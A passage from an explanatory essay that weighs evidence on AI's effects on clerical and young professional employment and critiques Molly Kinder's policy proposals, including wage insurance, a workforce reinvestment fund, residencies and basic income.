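In the first row, among women with at most a high school diploma, employment growth was about 9.5 percent lower in an occupation that scored 2 than in one that scored 1. Among men with the same education, it was 8.8 percent higher. The men's figure is based on a small group, because most men without degrees drive trucks, build houses or do other work with low exposure. For graduates, neither the women's nor the men's figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

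This is the employment evidence that best fits Kinder's fear for clerical women, because the losses appear among women without degrees and grow with exposure to AI. So far, the figures for graduates don't support her forecast for professionals.

The overall figure for women is close to zero even though women without degrees lost ground, probably because the number of female graduates in exposed jobs grew. This shift could have happened without AI. Employers may now want degrees for office jobs that didn't require them before, much as they asked for more skills when they adopted earlier software. Or older women without degrees may be retiring while younger, better-educated women take their places.

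The choice of years makes the cause harder to identify. A baseline of 2017–19 avoids the pandemic months but not their lasting effects, such as remote work. The comparison also covers several years before ChatGPT's release, when clerical employment was already falling. If Pew repeated the calculation for two earlier periods and found no gap, the case that AI is the cause would be much stronger.

### Young workers and older clerks

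The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracks employment monthly, which makes the timing clearer. Its August 2026 update uses records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that use ADP for payroll. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

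Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 50 and over, growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations differed from growth in the least exposed fifth by less than 1 percentage point, well within the margin of error. This is a difficulty for Kinder's argument, because many clerical workers are over 55. If AI were already displacing them, growth among older workers should be lower in the most exposed occupations.

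The average might hide such losses, since it combines clerks with managers and engineers, whose numbers are growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separately examined occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, a group closer to clerical work. In those occupations, employment in exposed jobs also fell behind among workers up to age 30, and the researchers suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. This supports Kinder's argument a little, although these workers are much younger than 55.

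The cause of the gap fits Kinder's account better. The gap comes from reduced hiring, while young workers in exposed jobs are no more likely than before to leave or be laid off. Clerical work would disappear "one desk at a time," in her words, because older clerks keep their jobs and fewer young people join them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The difference between the most and least exposed occupations halves when they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records and 2 in a national census survey. Part of that discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

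Young women have done worse than young men in these records. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* that about 44 percent of the women work in the most exposed group of occupations, compared with 32 percent of the men. In that group, women's employment fell by 4.5 percent a year and men's by 2.5 percent, a gap of 2.0 points. Women's employment also lagged in the least exposed group, growing by 1.3 percent a year compared with 2.7 percent for men, a gap of 1.4 points. The researchers conclude that young women's larger losses come mainly from the occupations they work in. Muro similarly told CBS News that the vulnerability of the 6.1 million workers reflects "what women do in the economy rather than what they are."

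Pew found that the gap between men and women widens clearly with exposure, but in the payroll data it widens only slightly. The two studies cover different people and years. Pew's sample includes all ages, and its gap appears only among workers without degrees. Lichtenberg's figures are for 22- to 25-year-olds and combine women with and without degrees, so a large loss among high-school-educated women could be hard to see. Payroll data broken down by sex, age and education together would show whether young women without degrees are being shut out of office jobs, and whether older ones are losing them.

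## Worker voice and the policies Kinder proposes

Few of the workers Kinder worries about can bargain over how their employers use AI. In 2024 Kinder and colleagues called this a "great mismatch," because the industries most exposed to generative AI are among the least unionized. In 2023, 10 percent of American workers belonged to a union, but only 6 percent in the private sector. In finance, where executives were reportedly considering cuts to junior analyst jobs, unions represented 1 percent of workers.

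Union membership is higher in government, which employs about one in seven American workers. Nearly a third of government workers belong to unions. Many clerks in state capitals and college towns work for public employers, so existing unions could negotiate for some of them.

### What the Hollywood writers won

Kinder and colleagues use the contract that Hollywood writers won in 2023 after a strike as their example of worker power. The Writers Guild accepted AI in principle and negotiated a say in how studios use it, including limits on what it may replace. The contract also protects writers' intellectual property, employment levels and key parts of their pay. Because it covers all the major studios, none of them can undercut the others by replacing writers more freely.

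Bookkeepers would struggle to do the same. The writers already had a union and faced a small group of employers in one industry. A bookkeeper may be one of two in an office, and the others in town work for unrelated companies. In 2026 Kinder added that no major organization represents clerical workers. Unions and advocacy groups could introduce her to screenwriters, grocery cashiers and nursing assistants, but she found clerical workers to interview only through a website that recruits research participants.

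Kinder and colleagues considered several substitutes for a union. One is a sector council, which sets standards for a whole industry. California created one for fast food in 2023, with members from companies and labor. But clerks work in every industry, so it isn't clear which council would represent them. European works councils, in which employees' representatives discuss changes with their own company's management, would avoid that problem.

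Governments could also attach conditions to contracts and grants. A company that sells to a state might have to consult its staff before introducing AI. This would cover clerks in many industries, but only at companies that want public money. Kinder and colleagues also want a standard for "employer-deployers," organizations that use AI in their own work without developing it. Responsible employer-deployers would involve workers in redesigning their jobs, share the gains with them and help those who have to leave. No such standard existed in 2024, and a voluntary one would have the least effect on companies determined to cut labor costs.

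### Slowing the losses

By 2026 Kinder was talking less about bargaining and more about the pace of job loss. Two years earlier, she and her colleagues had written that it was "not yet clear" what government should do. In her June interview with Platformer, her first priority was to slow job losses, because the United States is bad at helping people afterward. She would use taxes and regulation to make companies keep workers longer or try harder to find them other roles. She does not want "protectionist walls," but she did not say how long a company should have to wait before cutting jobs or what it would owe if it didn't wait.

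Kinder's urgency is partly political, because she thinks the professionals who lose their jobs in the "messy middle" would cause a larger backlash than factory workers did. Professional and managerial work is now the country's largest occupational category, Kinder writes, and its workers have more to lose. Someone who goes from a $250,000 job to a $50,000 service job loses 80 percent of her income, compared with about 42 percent for someone who goes from a $60,000 factory job to a $35,000 warehouse job. Many professionals also borrowed heavily for their degrees. They vote at high rates, know how to organize and live near the people who write the laws. She argues that politicians who could ignore a distant factory town for thirty years won't be able to ignore their own neighbors and children.

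She illustrates the fall with two people who each used to earn about $200,000. One, a former official at the US foreign aid agency, was considering a teaching job that paid about $80,000. The other, a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties, was earning $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. Neither lost a job to AI, and although their stories show how hard such a fall is, they aren't evidence of how common it will be.

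Clark, a witness with experience in workforce development, cited the "messy middle" in Senate testimony. The political forecast is less certain. Professionals tend to have more savings and transferable skills than clerks, so many might find new work before organizing. If they did organize, Congress might protect lawyers and analysts and still ignore clerks. One reader of the essay replied that nurses, teachers and service workers had lived through their own messy middle for decades, and nobody named it because "the people living it didn't write policy memos."

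### The case against universal basic income

In Silicon Valley, Kinder often hears universal basic income proposed as a simpler answer. It would pay everyone regularly, whether or not they work. She opposes it for the messy middle, though she accepts that a world without work would need something like it.

Kinder assumes that AI will displace only some workers, mainly people who could work from home during the pandemic. Nurses, builders, police officers and cleaners will still have to work in person, often for modest pay. If the government paid everyone enough to replace a software engineer's $200,000 salary, people would leave these in-person jobs, or employers would have to raise wages enormously to keep them. If it paid much less, she argues, displaced workers would be as angry as before.

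But people would keep a universal payment if they took a job. A hospital cleaner who earns $40,000 would have $240,000 with the job and $200,000 without it, before taxes. Kinder's conclusion therefore depends on how many people would still work for the extra $40,000. In a trial run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income American adults received $1,000 a month for three years and worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. That reduction is small, but so was the payment, and many more people would probably quit if they received $200,000 a year.

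Nobody could pay that much anyway, since paying it to roughly 260 million adults would take $52 trillion a year, well above the American economy's total output. But Kinder dismisses the smaller payment too quickly. The engineer told her he would need about $50,000 in most of the country, or $70,000 in the Bay Area, to feel he wasn't falling through the cracks. If he makes $35,000 from driving, a payment of $15,000 would bring him to the lower figure. He might still be furious about his lost career, but he would be much better off. The cost of this payment, about $4 trillion a year for all adults, is a better objection to it than its effect on work.

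Kinder also doubts that people earning $40,000 or $60,000 would tolerate permanent checks for former engineers who do no work. This is a weak objection to a universal payment, since those workers would get one too. It applies better to the payments she prefers, which would go only to displaced workers.

Some politicians propose smaller or conditional payments. Senator Bernie Sanders would have the government take half of each large AI company and pay Americans a 5 percent annual dividend from the resulting fund, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The fund would need $5.2 trillion to pay 260 million adults $1,000 each per year, so the dividend is unlikely to lead hospital workers to quit in large numbers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a House candidate's plan for payments that would start only if AI displaced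 a meaningful number of workers.

### Residencies and the reinvestment fund

Kinder's most detailed proposal is for young people who can't get a first professional job. Junior lawyers and consultants learn their trade while reviewing documents and building slide decks, and AI is getting good at both. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have modeled AI's effect on this kind of training. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that AI "risks destroying that system."

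In *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, an op-ed that Brookings published in January 2026, Kinder proposed training entry-level workers the way hospitals train medical residents. Residents treat real patients from the start, while senior doctors explain their reasoning and gradually give them more independence. A law resident would similarly watch negotiations, practice courtroom arguments and later lead cases, instead of spending years on documents.

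This training is expensive. Taxpayers subsidize it for doctors through Medicare, but Kinder thinks companies should pay to train lawyers and consultants. Firms that automate entry-level jobs would pay into an "AI workforce reinvestment fund" and get money back only if they trained young people.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm $100,000 a year and used to do work worth that much. If AI leaves her with work worth $60,000, the firm loses $40,000 a year on her. It will stop hiring trainees unless it expects their later work to make up the loss, or the fund covers it.

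The United Kingdom already charges larger employers a payroll levy, which they can reclaim only through approved training. Kinder's fund would be harder to run. Officials would have to decide which firms had automated junior jobs and which had just had a bad year. Researchers with payroll records for millions of workers haven't settled that question. A new firm that never employed juniors would have none to cut, so it might pay nothing. Other firms could claim money for training they would have provided anyway.

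Residencies also depend on judgment remaining scarce. Kinder writes in the op-ed that AI can't build judgment. But she told Platformer that doctors fear AI will get good at the core of their work, such as diagnosis, and she argues more broadly that expert thinking may become cheap. If it does, residencies will prepare people for jobs that are disappearing.

Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, proposed an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund in her US Senate campaign in the spring of 2026. Kinder said that the economist David Autor had polled the idea for her and that it was "wildly popular." Accounts of the plan differ on who would pay. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* describes funding it with a tax on large corporations' use of AI. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a charge on companies that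 automate away jobs, plus a separate "token tax" on AI use to support food aid and Medicaid. A tax on use doesn't require proof that AI replaced anyone, but it also applies to companies whose AI helps their workers.

McMorrow left the race on July 5, according to CBS News' *Mallory McMorrow suspends Senate campaign in Michigan* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, whose AI policies concentrated on data centers, won the nomination, CBS News reported in *Abdul El-Sayed projected to win Michigan Democratic Senate primary, defeating Haley Stevens* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed a related federal fund to which leading AI companies would contribute, according to his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America*.

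Claude Corps, a private program, comes closer to a working residency. Anthropic has committed $150 million to the program, which plans to place 1,000 early-career people with nonprofits for a year and pay them $85,000 each, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Applicants don't need a degree.

### Wage insurance

Kinder considers wage insurance "a must" for older workers. Under this insurance, when someone takes a lower-paid job, the government temporarily makes up part of the difference in pay.

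The United States has tried this on a small scale. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, paid eligible workers aged 50 and older half of their lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Their new jobs had to pay less than a set limit, usually $50,000. The table applies that formula to two of Kinder's examples, a bookkeeper who becomes a cashier and the engineer who drives for Uber.

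| | Bookkeeper | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Old pay | $49,000 | $200,000 |
| New pay | $32,000 | $35,000 |
| Annual loss | $17,000 | $165,000 |
| Half of the loss | $8,500 | $82,500 |
| Average yearly payment under the cap | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of the loss covered | 29% | 3% |

With the cap, the insurance helps the bookkeeper noticeably and the engineer hardly at all. If the cap were removed, the largest checks would go to people who used to earn the most, and taxpayers who earn much less would help fund them. Either way, the insurance doesn't help someone who can't find a job, and some employers might offer lower wages if they knew the government would top them up.

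People who disagree about much else support the idea. Anthropic included wage insurance in its policy recommendations. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic governor and commerce secretary, wants to persuade governors to test wage top-ups. She says in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that philanthropy will have to provide much of the money. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that Raise Us, a new initiative, plans to offer companies incentives to retrain workers instead of laying them off.

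### Creating jobs and improving care work

If companies don't create enough good jobs, Kinder thinks the government may have to. Washington invested in infrastructure partly to provide jobs for men who had lost factory work, and she wants an equivalent for office workers, perhaps in jobs that address social problems. She doesn't say how the government would create these jobs or what they would pay. A million jobs at $100,000 would cost $100 billion a year in wages alone, but jobs at $50,000 would leave many professionals far below their old income.

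Some Democrats have gone further. In August 2026 three House members introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and use the money for a "Work Protection Administration" that would create jobs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Tom Steyer's campaign promised guaranteed jobs for Californians affected by AI, partly funded by a token tax (*Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*). Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, has also called for more industrial policy, though he hasn't endorsed these plans.

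Kinder is also trying to improve jobs that AI is unlikely to take. She told Allison about a pilot in which AI would help home care workers do more clinical tasks for better pay. Older people would get more skilled help at home, but the workers would earn more only if families or public insurers paid more for it. The pilot also resembles the AI-guided ultrasound that worries Kinder, because home care workers who take over part of nurses' work could push down nurses' pay.

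### Programs that missed clerical women

Kinder argues that earlier efforts to help displaced workers overlooked clerical women. Her main example is Trade Adjustment Assistance. She writes that its designers had manufacturing in mind and that clerical workers weren't eligible for its special benefits. The claim about eligibility is too sweeping, because Congress extended the program to service workers in 2009, with later interruptions. But applicants had to have lost their jobs to foreign trade, so workers replaced by technology didn't qualify, whether they were typists or welders.

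Her apprenticeship figures are more persuasive. Women are 14 percent of registered apprentices. The most common occupation for female apprentices is nursing assistant, which pays about $40,000, while for men it is electrician, which pays about $68,000. Only 4 percent of electrician apprentices are women. Retraining may also not appeal to clerical workers. Neely reports that Kinder interviewed dozens of recent graduates and clerical workers, and none wanted to retrain for a data center job.

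Kinder wants a response designed for these women, but her most detailed proposal mainly serves graduates. The reinvestment fund and residencies are for fields like law, consulting and finance, which usually require a degree. Retention rules could protect a clerk from a layoff but wouldn't help a younger woman the company never hires.

Wage insurance fits clerical workers better, because many of them are older and even a capped payment would cover a useful part of a bookkeeper's wage loss. The home care pilot would also reach women without degrees, but it would have to raise pay a lot to match a bookkeeper's. The reinvestment fund could reach younger women if it paid for apprenticeships in payroll or medical billing, but Kinder expects AI to take those jobs.
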